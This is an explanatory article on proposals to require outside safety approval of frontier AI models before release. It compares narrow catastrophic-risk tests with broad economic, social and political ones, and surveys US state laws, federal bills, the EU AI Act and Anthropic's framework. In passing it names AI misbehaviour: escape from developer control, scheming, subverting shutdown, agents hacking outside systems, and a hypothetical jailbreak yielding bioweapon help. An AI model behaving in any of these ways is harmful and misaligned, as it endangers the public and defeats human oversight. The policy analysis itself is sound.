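# Conditional safety approval for frontier AI: requiring proof of economic, social and political safety before release

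## What conditional approval is, and how frontier models are released today

Conditional approval is a proposed rule that would prevent a developer from releasing a new model, if it is among the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, until someone outside the company had checked that it met a stated safety condition. Regulators already require this kind of check for medicines and airliners, but AI models are mostly released without one. As of December 2026, the company that builds a model usually decides when to release it, and the law mainly governs what the company must publish and report.

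People who want to change this disagree about what the condition should be. Some would limit it to a short list of catastrophes, such as biological weapons or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Others want it to also cover jobs, harm to users, and the effect on elections and political power. The proposals are spread across separate bills, papers and campaign statements, so it matters what each text would require.

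### Models, evaluations and deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those that run leading chatbots and coding agents. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and they have mostly based it on computing power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the wording before final passage), covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

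Computing power is only a proxy for danger. Belfield (2024) concedes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that it would be more direct to regulate by what a model can do. However, people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a committee of Chinese and foreign experts, instead defines frontier AI by capability, sets no fixed threshold, and includes the agents that developers build on top of models. This definition fits how people now use AI, but a regulator would find it harder to prove that a given system is or is not covered.

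An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators might quiz a model on virology or give it a practice computer network to attack. They might also hire people to try to get it to answer requests it normally refuses, which is called red teaming.

Deployment means making the model available to people outside the company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* excludes access granted mainly for research or evaluation, so outside testers can work on a model before it is deployed. Internal use, where the developer's own staff and systems run the model, is not deployment either, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without triggering a rule that applies at release. The engrossed bill that became the act addresses internal use separately. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any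 assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

### What happens after a bad test result

Suppose a company is two weeks from launching a model. Evaluators find that a person with no laboratory training can get past the model's refusals by rephrasing requests for an afternoon, and obtain usable help toward a biological weapon. The company thinks its account monitoring would catch anyone who tried. What happens next depends on which of five kinds of rule applies.

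A disclosure rule requires the company to publish the finding or a summary of it, but the company can still launch on schedule. The only pressure on the company comes from customers, journalists and legislators, who can react to what they read.

Under an audit rule, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its safety procedures, not whether the model is safe. A company can pass the audit with a weakness still in its model if it ran every test it had promised, recorded the bad result and had the right committee weigh it. If the company skipped a step, the auditor reports the lapse, but this may well happen months after launch because audits are usually yearly.

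A participation gate stops the company from launching until it has submitted the model for testing. Even if the testers reproduce the result, the company may then launch, because the gate doesn't require any particular score. The gate still helps if the testers work for the government, because officials learn of the weakness before the public gets the model and can pressure the company in private.

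With a pass gate, the company cannot launch the model until the reviewer accepts the test results. Belfield calls this "release gate regulation" and describes a regulator who can order more tests, more safeguards or further training if the tests do not show acceptable safety. A refusal may therefore start a negotiation rather than ban the model. The burden of proof also moves to the company, so the reviewer does not have to prove that the release would harm anyone.

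Liability after harm does not stop the company from releasing the model. If someone later uses the model to hurt people, the victims or the state can sue, and the evaluators' finding becomes evidence that the company knew of the danger. Fear of that lawsuit may lead the company to fix the model on its own. But a large enough attack could do more damage than any company can pay for, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no added reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

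Legislators can combine these rules, and usually would, but only the pass gate lets an outsider keep a model off the market because of its test results. "Mandatory testing" can mean either a participation gate or a pass gate, so a bill described that way may or may not include a veto.

### What "safe" would have to cover

A pass gate also needs a definition of failure. A narrow test would look only at catastrophic risk, and Illinois again supplies a precise version. The engrossed bill counts a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to take one of three forms:

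- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

A broad test would add three conditions. Economic safety means that release will not cause unacceptable harm to employment, wages, competition or the distribution of income. A model might fail this condition if it let firms drop most of a region's call-center staff within a year, faster than those people could find other work. Social safety means that release will not cause unacceptable harm to users or communities, as a companion chatbot would if it deepened suicidal thinking in teenagers. Political safety concerns elections, civil liberties and the distribution of power. It would cover a model that let a small security office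 read and score every citizen's messages, work that once took thousands of officers.

None of these examples fits comfortably within the Illinois definition. The call-center layoffs would result from many separate, lawful decisions by employers rather than a single incident, and lost wages are not property damage. The chatbot might harm more than 50 teenagers, but one at a time and in none of the listed ways. The surveillance case involves no listed incident. It would also be excluded if the security office were federal and acting lawfully, because the bill expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

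A model's ability to help design a pathogen is largely a property of the model, but whether it causes unacceptable unemployment also depends on what employers do with it, how fast they do it, and what a society will accept, given that some people will gain from the same change.

The World Internet Conference's report counts effects on employment and education among the risks that build up gradually, and recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for such risks. It recommends tests and capability thresholds before deployment where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. This division is sensible, but it does not settle the argument for a narrow test, because a change in who holds political power can build up slowly and also be very hard to reverse.

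The choice of test alone can decide the outcome. Suppose the reviewer accepts the company's fix for the weapons problem, but a credible forecast shows the model displacing a tenth of a country's office workers within two years. The model would launch under a narrow pass gate but have to wait under a broad one.

### Where the idea came from

The modern debate dates from 2023. That May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee that AI needed a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines.

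*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller version that summer. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave three reasons for treating frontier models as a special case: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is released, and the capabilities spread quickly to others. The paper argued that governments would need safety standards, visibility into developers' work, and a means of enforcement. Its options for enforcement included a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, and a license for deployment and perhaps for development. It said that results from risk assessments "should determine whether and how the model is deployed", with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to release with safeguards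 to no release.

This paper does not settle on licensing, although people sometimes cite it as the source of the idea. It warns against both overregulation and delay, and admits that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute. It focuses on severe risks to public safety and calls for other policies to handle AI's wider harms. Even so, it already includes a political harm among its examples of dangerous capabilities, listing highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation alongside biological weapons.

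Belfield later sketched how such a regime could develop in stages. Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would also run tests, and eventually regulators could decide whether to authorize deployment. Western governments have so far reached the early stages.

### What binds developers in December 2026

China makes providers of public chatbots file with the government. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order led to a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers, and that same month the Trump administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, as the Center for American Progress recounts. The five most important other instruments are the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice, laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a White House accord, and none of these five requires a model to pass an outsider's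 test before release.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a broad view of risk. It places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to carry "systemic risk" once their training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code singles out four risks for full treatment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It also gives public mental health, economic security and democratic processes as examples of what developers should consider when looking for other risks. Developers that sign the Code promise not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable by their own criteria. They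 report to the EU's AI Office but do not have to wait for its approval. The Commission can order a model off the market after release.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three laws require large developers to adopt a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' note *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. These are disclosure rules, in the terms used above. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with parts of the EU Act as rules under which developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.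 Lawmakers estimate that the three states together account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July.

Illinois added an audit requirement, the first for frontier developers in any US law. Under the engrossed text, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

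Under the same text, from January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. Filing the statement and paying the fee are enough to meet this condition on release.

The company with the weapons problem could therefore launch in Illinois in 2028. It would have to publish summaries of its risk assessment and the results by launch day, with redactions where public safety or trade secrets required them. It could not make materially false claims about the danger. Its auditor would check its compliance at some point in the year.

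President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI) on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is not a law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump described it to reporters as morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

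Each company pledged to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The controls are to cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. These examples do not include jobs, children or elections. The auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording printed in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Even if an auditor found that the detection worked and had revealed a serious danger, the company would still decide whether to launch the model.

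The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They have until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditor is due, to set minimum internal standards for those controls. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quoted from a Reuters report. The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and a company that hires its auditor on December 31 can release a new model the next day.

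## The case for requiring economic, social and political safety before release

Supporters of a broad test point out that the company that releases a model keeps most of the profit, while much of the harm can fall on people who had no say in the decision. Suppose a developer expects to earn $5 billion from a new model, and its customers expect to gain another $3 billion. The model also has a 5% chance of doing $200 billion of damage to other people, of which the company could pay at most $20 billion before it went bankrupt. The company's expected share of the damage is $1 billion, so it expects to come out $4 billion ahead. The total expected damage is $10 billion, so an honest board that calculated the risk correctly could still approve a release with an expected net loss to society of $2 billion.

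A developer pays almost nothing for many of the harms that a broad test adds. When employers lawfully replace staff with a model, no court makes the developer pay the lost wages. In March 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to halt the building of AI data centers. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from Sanders's office, she blamed the absence of federal AI legislation for surveillance by US immigration agents, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and higher electric bills.

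Layoffs fit this argument less well than the other harms. Part of what workers lose in wages goes to employers as lower costs and to customers as lower prices, so layoffs can make a country richer in total while ruining some of its people. The argument for economic safety is therefore largely about who should gain. A reviewer who refuses a model because of layoffs is choosing between workers and the employers and customers who would benefit. Refusing a chatbot because it deepens suicidal thinking in teenagers doesn't involve that choice, since no one has a claim to that outcome.

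Some harms are also hard to reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. A firm that has reorganized its offices around AI is unlikely to rehire its old staff if the government later changes its policy. Political harm may be the hardest to undo, because officials with the power to watch everyone can monitor the people trying to remove them from office. The findings of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), quote Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison's prediction that constant recording will keep citizens "on their best behavior."

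If people can correct one kind of mistake but not the other, it makes sense to give up something to wait and learn more. It is harder to say how much, since waiting also permanently harms some of the people the model would have helped.

### Other industries show safety first

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies should be treated like other companies. In his testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he said that companies in other powerful industries must innovate and also convince independent, government-appointed experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms.

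He proposed to begin with child safety because he estimated that about 95% of both Republicans and Democrats in the United States support it. Once legislators had set that precedent, they could add other standards, such as bans on selling a model that taught terrorists to make biological weapons or releasing one that could overthrow the government. This plan would build a fairly broad test one popular step at a time, although his examples in that answer did not include jobs.

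Akash Wasil and his co-authors drew on the same precedents in *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on how regulators could manage the risks of advanced AI. Makers of infant cribs often have to supply evidence that their product is safe, and designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. These requirements apply even when nobody has found a danger.

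The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the *Challenger* space shuttle. Seals on the shuttle's rockets had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman argued that those flights did not guarantee the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion. By the same reasoning, a million harmless conversations with a model are weak evidence about what it will do in a situation nobody has tried, particularly if its developer cannot explain why it behaved well.

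The precedents support some parts of a broad test better than others. Crib inspectors check whether a crib could hurt a baby, not whether the factory will put carpenters out of work, and drug regulators do not refuse a pill because it will reduce the need for surgery. Tegmark's comparison therefore works well for suicide risk and biological weapons, but less well for effects on employment or the distribution of power, which most product regulators have never had to judge.

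Merger control is a precedent for reviewing economic effects in advance. US authorities can ask a court to block a merger because it would probably harm competition, which is an effect on a market rather than a defect in a product. But the government has to prove its case. Requiring a developer to prove that a model will not damage the labor market would go further, because it would put the burden of proof on the developer.

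### Leverage before release

A company that needs permission to release a model has a reason to bargain. Before release, officials can ask for a slower rollout, money to retrain workers or limits on sales to police forces in return for approval. A year after release, employers have rebuilt their work around the model, investors are counting on the revenue, and many voters have come to like it. All of them will resist a law that takes it away.

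Requiring approval before release also changes who benefits from government inaction. At present, a developer can release a model unless legislators act, so stalling a bill protects the developer. Under an approval requirement, the developer can't release the model until a reviewer approves it, and so needs the government to act.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez applied this reasoning to data centers. Their bill, which Sanders introduced in the Senate as S. 4214, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the halt. The halt would continue if Congress deadlocked. The release from Sanders's office said the purpose was to give democracy "a chance to catch up," and Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the lawmakers wanted to buy time for strong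 federal rules.

One condition is that future laws must require the federal government to "review and approve" AI products before release. The review must ensure that products are "safe and effective" and don't threaten working families' health and well-being, people's privacy and civil rights, or humanity's future. A reviewer could apply this test to individual models, rejecting one and approving a safer one the next month.

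The bill's other conditions apply to society. The laws must ensure that workers share in the economic gains from AI, including through policies "to prevent job displacement" and by sharing the companies' wealth with the public. New data centers must not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, and they must have local consent, receive no subsidies, and create union jobs. No developer could meet the conditions on jobs and wealth by improving its model, because they depend on what Congress does about taxes and labor law and are met either for every company or for none.

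It isn't clear whether the bill would let a reviewer refuse a single model because of expected layoffs. The phrase "the health and well-being of working families" is broad enough to include layoffs. But the bill handles job displacement in a separate clause, which suggests that its drafters expected to address it mainly through economic policy.

The text leaves most of the review to be defined later. It names no agency and sets no threshold for harm. The phrase "safe and effective" is familiar from drug law, where regulators approve a medicine for a stated condition, but a general-purpose model has no single use for which a reviewer could judge it effective. The text also states no exception to "do not threaten" for a small risk or a large benefit.

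The bill would also affect releases only indirectly, because it halts the construction of data centers. Companies could still train new models in their existing data centers and release them without review, but they would lose room to grow. A later Congress could also repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The conditions are best read as a statement of what the sponsors want from the industry in return for allowing construction. The bill would also withhold computing hardware from countries without comparable laws.

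### Broad grounds without a pass mark

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal included economic and political harm in a bill on AI testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would create a Department of Energy program to test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The tests would gather data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents," which include loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming" (a system deceiving the people who run it). They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets."

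That last item is loosely drafted. The bill defines loss of control in seven clauses and defines scheming, but it never defines a healthy labor market or a significant erosion of one. It also joins the three harms with "and," so on a literal reading, a model that put millions of people out of work would cause an adverse incident only if it also damaged civil liberties and competition. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since another part of the bill lists threats to competition and to civil liberties separately, but a department designing a test would need to know which reading applies.

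Under S. 2938, a developer may not deploy a covered model unless it takes part in the program and hands over what the department requests, which can include the model's code, weights and training data. The fine for refusing is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. At that minimum, a year of refusal would cost $365 million, which the richest developers could afford. At the end of testing the developer receives a formal report on the risks, but the bill doesn't require the report to be favorable, or require the developer to wait for it before launching.

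The program is meant to inform a later decision about stronger rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The plan would have to assess whether the tested systems could threaten competition, "including in labor markets," or undermine civil liberties. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. S. 2938 therefore provides a way to collect evidence for requiring broad safety approval before release, but Congress would have to pass another law to impose that requirement.

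Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into outside systems and Anthropic and OpenAI employees had publicly voiced their fears. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote to congressional leaders, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted past Election Day, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

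Senators in both parties told the Associated Press that they expected none of the AI bills to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment."

S. 2938 had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, was negotiating a different AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that these talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election.

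At a subcommittee hearing the next day, Blumenthal again urged support for S. 2938. Hawley used the hearing to promote a new bill that would make developers liable for reckless design (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). That bill relies on penalties after harm has occurred. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on October 1 that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Warner in the Senate.

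These weeks are fairly good evidence for the argument about leverage. Alarm was high, S. 2938 had a sponsor from each party, and several heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Congress still did not act, and developers needed no new permission to release models in the meantime. However, a law creating a pass gate would have to get through the same Congress.

Sanders did propose requiring approval before release that month, with Representative Greg Casar, but on different grounds. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that beats humans at most kinds of thinking, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules, according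 to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Casar argued for the bill by saying in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that advanced AI is less regulated "than the average food truck." The sponsors' official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, focuses on dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, making unauthorized cyberattacks or overthrowing the government, and does not mention jobs or wages.

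Sanders has pursued those through a separate bill, introduced in June, that would create a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) mentions that bill and describes the superintelligence ban as unlikely to pass, even though several employees of leading AI companies endorse it. The moratorium bill therefore has broad grounds but doesn't provide for a reviewer, and the bill that would create one contains little about economic safety.

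### How safe would be safe enough

Wasil and his co-authors offer the most precise standard. Regulators would list the risks that matter and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and the developer would have to show that its work kept each risk below the limit. In their illustrative table, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control; 1 in 10,000 for a widespread rise in discrimination and for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions; and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock and for an unprecedented concentration of power.

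These numbers show how a broad test could treat harms differently. Under them, a regulator would accept a hundred times more risk of an economic shock than of a biological catastrophe. The looser limit for concentrated power is harder to defend, because taking power back from someone who has it may be difficult. The paper says, however, that its figures are only examples and do not rank the risks.

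The proposal doesn't specify what period or activity the limits cover. Suppose regulators applied the 1 in 1,000 limit to each release separately, developers released 20 frontier models a year, and each model carried exactly the permitted risk. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one economic shock over ten years would be about 18%. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, it would be about 0.2%. A regulator would have to limit the total risk for the whole industry, or for each year, to know how much risk it was accepting.

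The evidence proposed in the paper also covers fewer risks than the paper lists. Developers would submit tests of the model's behavior, studies of its internal workings, and evidence about how they trained it. They would also show that they had good information security, a strong safety culture and emergency plans. This evidence could help a regulator judge whether a model might escape control, but not how quickly employers will replace accountants. Whether anyone can forecast such effects well enough for an approval decision is a separate problem.

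Under Tegmark's standard, a model that harmed some people could pass if it helped others enough, so a reviewer who expected heavy layoffs and large medical benefits might approve it. The moratorium bill's wording does not allow benefits to offset harms, so a reviewer who took it literally would have to refuse the same model if the layoffs threatened working families.

The 2025 statement on superintelligence was signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, among others. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in." The moratorium bill quotes the statement among its findings. Requiring buy-in gives the public a say even if every expert is satisfied, on the view that a change this large needs consent as well as safety. But the quoted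 words don't specify who decides when there is enough consensus or buy-in, and they apply to the development of a hypothetical kind of AI, not to the release of new chatbots.

| Proposal | Who judges | On what grounds | To what standard | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill (S. 4214) | The federal government | Product safety, working families, privacy, civil rights, humanity's future; jobs and shared wealth as separate conditions | "Safe and effective," and no threat to the listed interests | The agency, the tests, and any limit on releases during the halt |
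| S. 2938 | Department of Energy | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, scheming, civil liberties, competition, labor markets | Participation only | A power to refuse; harm to individual users, such as children |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of AI | Mainly dangerous capabilities and loss of control | Approval under rules still to come; a ban on superintelligence | Jobs and wages, in the official summary |
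| Superintelligence statement | Scientists and the public | Safety and control | Broad consensus and strong public buy-in | AI short of superintelligence; a way to measure consent |
| Tegmark's testimony | Independent experts appointed by government | Child safety first, then national security | Benefits outweigh harms | Jobs; a method for weighing |
| *Affirmative safety* | Regulators | Eight risks, including economic shock and concentration of power | Probability below a set limit | The period each limit covers; evidence about economic effects |

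### Whether the burden of proof is a ban in disguise

Critics object that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe. If the law demands proof, officials who enforce it as written will have to refuse every model, and the rule will amount to a ban. If officials relax it, the requirement may have little to do with safety. They might ask for a dossier thousands of pages long that only companies with large compliance departments can produce. Or they might accept proof of something narrow and easy to check, such as that a model never prints a racial slur, and leave the serious dangers unexamined.

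*Affirmative safety* itself supplies evidence for this objection. In 2024, Wasil and his co-authors acknowledged that AI systems were highly vulnerable to attacks on their safeguards, and that nobody could guarantee that a powerful model would report its beliefs accurately. They knew of few formal guarantees of safety for frontier systems, and of no case in which research into such models' internal mechanisms had meaningfully strengthened an argument that one was safe. A company that had to show less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe with those tools would be relying mostly on guesswork.

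The best reply is that regulators can approve a product without proof that it is safe. They approve reactors that have some chance of core damage, and medicines that have side effects. For AI, they could set a limit on risk that ordinary models can meet, and accept many kinds of evidence that a model meets it. For a small update to a model that millions of people have used for a year, the evidence would include the record of that use. A company with a more capable model might first get approval to serve a limited group of customers under close monitoring, then use what it learned to apply for a wider release. If regulators refused an application, they would tell the company what evidence was missing.

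If a developer cannot show that the risk of a catastrophe is below even a lenient limit, say 1 in 1,000, the reviewer has learned something important about the model, and most people would want the company to wait. The rule would then work as a ban, but only until the evidence improved. Some supporters are open about wanting a ban. The superintelligence statement, for example, calls for a prohibition and names the conditions for lifting it.

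A badly designed procedure can still turn an approval requirement into a ban, whatever the standard. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, advanced development stays paused until the new department is fully staffed, so a president might be able to prolong the pause just by leaving some posts empty. The moratorium bill requires Congress to pass a new law before construction can resume, so a minority of senators could keep the halt in place by blocking the vote.

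The reply is weaker for economic safety than for weapons. A developer can retrain a model until it stops helping people make pathogens, and the model will still be useful for nearly everything else. The developer can't train away job displacement in the same way, because the ability that lets a model replace an office worker is largely what customers pay for. The critics would be right if a reviewer applied the moratorium bill's goal of preventing job displacement to each product, because a developer could then pass only by selling a worse model.

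*Affirmative safety* contains a more workable version of the test in its table, which lists the risk of an unexpected economic shock "without adequate societal preparations." Under that wording, a model that displaced many workers could still pass if society had prepared for the shock. The reviewer would ask whether the country was ready for the model, a condition that companies and governments can meet. A company might give employers and unions six months' notice, release the model in stages, or pay into a retraining fund. A government might extend unemployment insurance before the launch.

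The developer would still not control much of that preparation. A company could do everything asked of it and then wait for years because Congress had not passed an insurance bill. A statute could prevent this by giving the government a deadline, after which the company could release the model whether or not Congress had acted. But the company would then have less reason to bargain, and its allies in Congress could wait for the deadline to pass.

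## The case for a veto limited to catastrophic risks

Many people who want the government to be able to block dangerous AI models don't think it should block one for putting people out of work. They don't deny that AI could do that, or that it could give too much power to whoever controls it, but they think taxes, income support and constitutional law would handle those problems better. They would let officials refuse a model only for a short list of catastrophic risks.

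One reason is that testers can look for the listed dangers in the model itself. They can put the model on a practice network and count the computers it breaks into. A second team could repeat the test before release and expect a similar count, whereas two competent economists forecasting layoffs could give very different answers.

A short list of grounds for refusal also limits what officials can do with their power. Nearly every useful model takes over some paid work, so an official who could refuse a model for harming employment could refuse almost any of them. An official with a grudge against one company could block its model and approve a rival's, citing labor statistics for both decisions. If the only grounds were dangers like biological weapons and cyberattacks, the company could challenge a refusal in court, using its test results as evidence.

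The best argument for a narrow test is that the government can compensate workers for lost wages without giving up a model's economic gains. Suppose a model would add $10 billion a year to employers' profits and take $6 billion a year out of workers' wages. Refusing the model would protect those wages but give up a net gain of $4 billion a year. If the government instead allowed the model, taxed employers $6 billion a year and paid it to the workers, the workers would have as much money as before and employers would still be $4 billion ahead. Payments can also reach people who lost their jobs to last year's models, but refusing a new model wouldn't help them. However, money doesn't replace everything people get from a job, and workers are compensated only if the government actually collects the tax and pays it out.

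### Anthropic's version of the veto

In June, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a detailed plan for a narrow veto, *Advanced AI Framework*. The plan would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Illinois, but the financial test would exempt smaller companies, such as a startup with $100 million in revenue and an $800 million research budget, whatever their models could do. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

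The plan focuses on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are all on the Illinois list. Anthropic says it chose risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects the list to change.

Developers would test their own models for these risks, publish summaries, and issue a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report and publish a review of it. A government agency would read all of this. Anthropic offers several options for what the agency could do next, and in the main one it could act if it found any of these violations:

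1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four categories, even with safeguards.

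The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could make the developer restrict a model already in use.

This is looser than a pass gate. If the company with the weapons problem had no earlier violations, it could launch without prior approval. If the evaluator later reported a significant risk, the agency could pursue a fine, a ban on the company's next model and perhaps limits on the current one. Anthropic says the aim is to "block or deter" unsafe models, and this design would rely more on deterrence.

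Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency that legislators could combine. The agency might have to sue the developer instead of punishing it directly, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe was imminent. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get a fast hearing in court.

Another of these restraints would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If government scientists with classified data found that a model could help make a pathogen, and the independent evaluator had missed it, the agency could not act on that finding. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had lacked time or access. This restraint protects developers from hostile officials by giving much of the decision to the evaluator, so it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the evaluator. Anthropic says a government agency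 could eventually do the evaluator's work, but that would return the judgment to officials.

### Separate laws for jobs and state power

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards. But he says this power "must be scoped to the above four specific risks" and must include protection against political favoritism.

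Amodei draws partly on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. When a company fixes its requirements in advance, he writes, rules that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He therefore supported only transparency laws in 2025 and asked for binding tests once he thought the dangers were clear. His argument is a good reason to wait until someone knows how to test for a danger before adding it to the law, but also a reason to distrust any fixed list, including his own, because the next serious danger may not be on it.

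For job losses, he proposes different policies. Wage insurance would pay people who had to take lower-paid jobs the difference between their old and new salaries. Employers would get tax breaks for keeping staff, and workers would get training grants. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, the government could tax the relevant companies or capital gains to support a large part of the workforce. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic published a separate economic framework with similar policies, plus capital accounts and a larger safety net.

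His proposals on state power mostly restrict what governments may do with AI. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, subject autonomous weapons to oversight by courts and legislatures, and stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk to analyze it. The ban on buying data would apply to a surveillance office whichever model it used. A release veto might not protect people from that office, because the officials deciding whether a model was politically safe might work for the same president.

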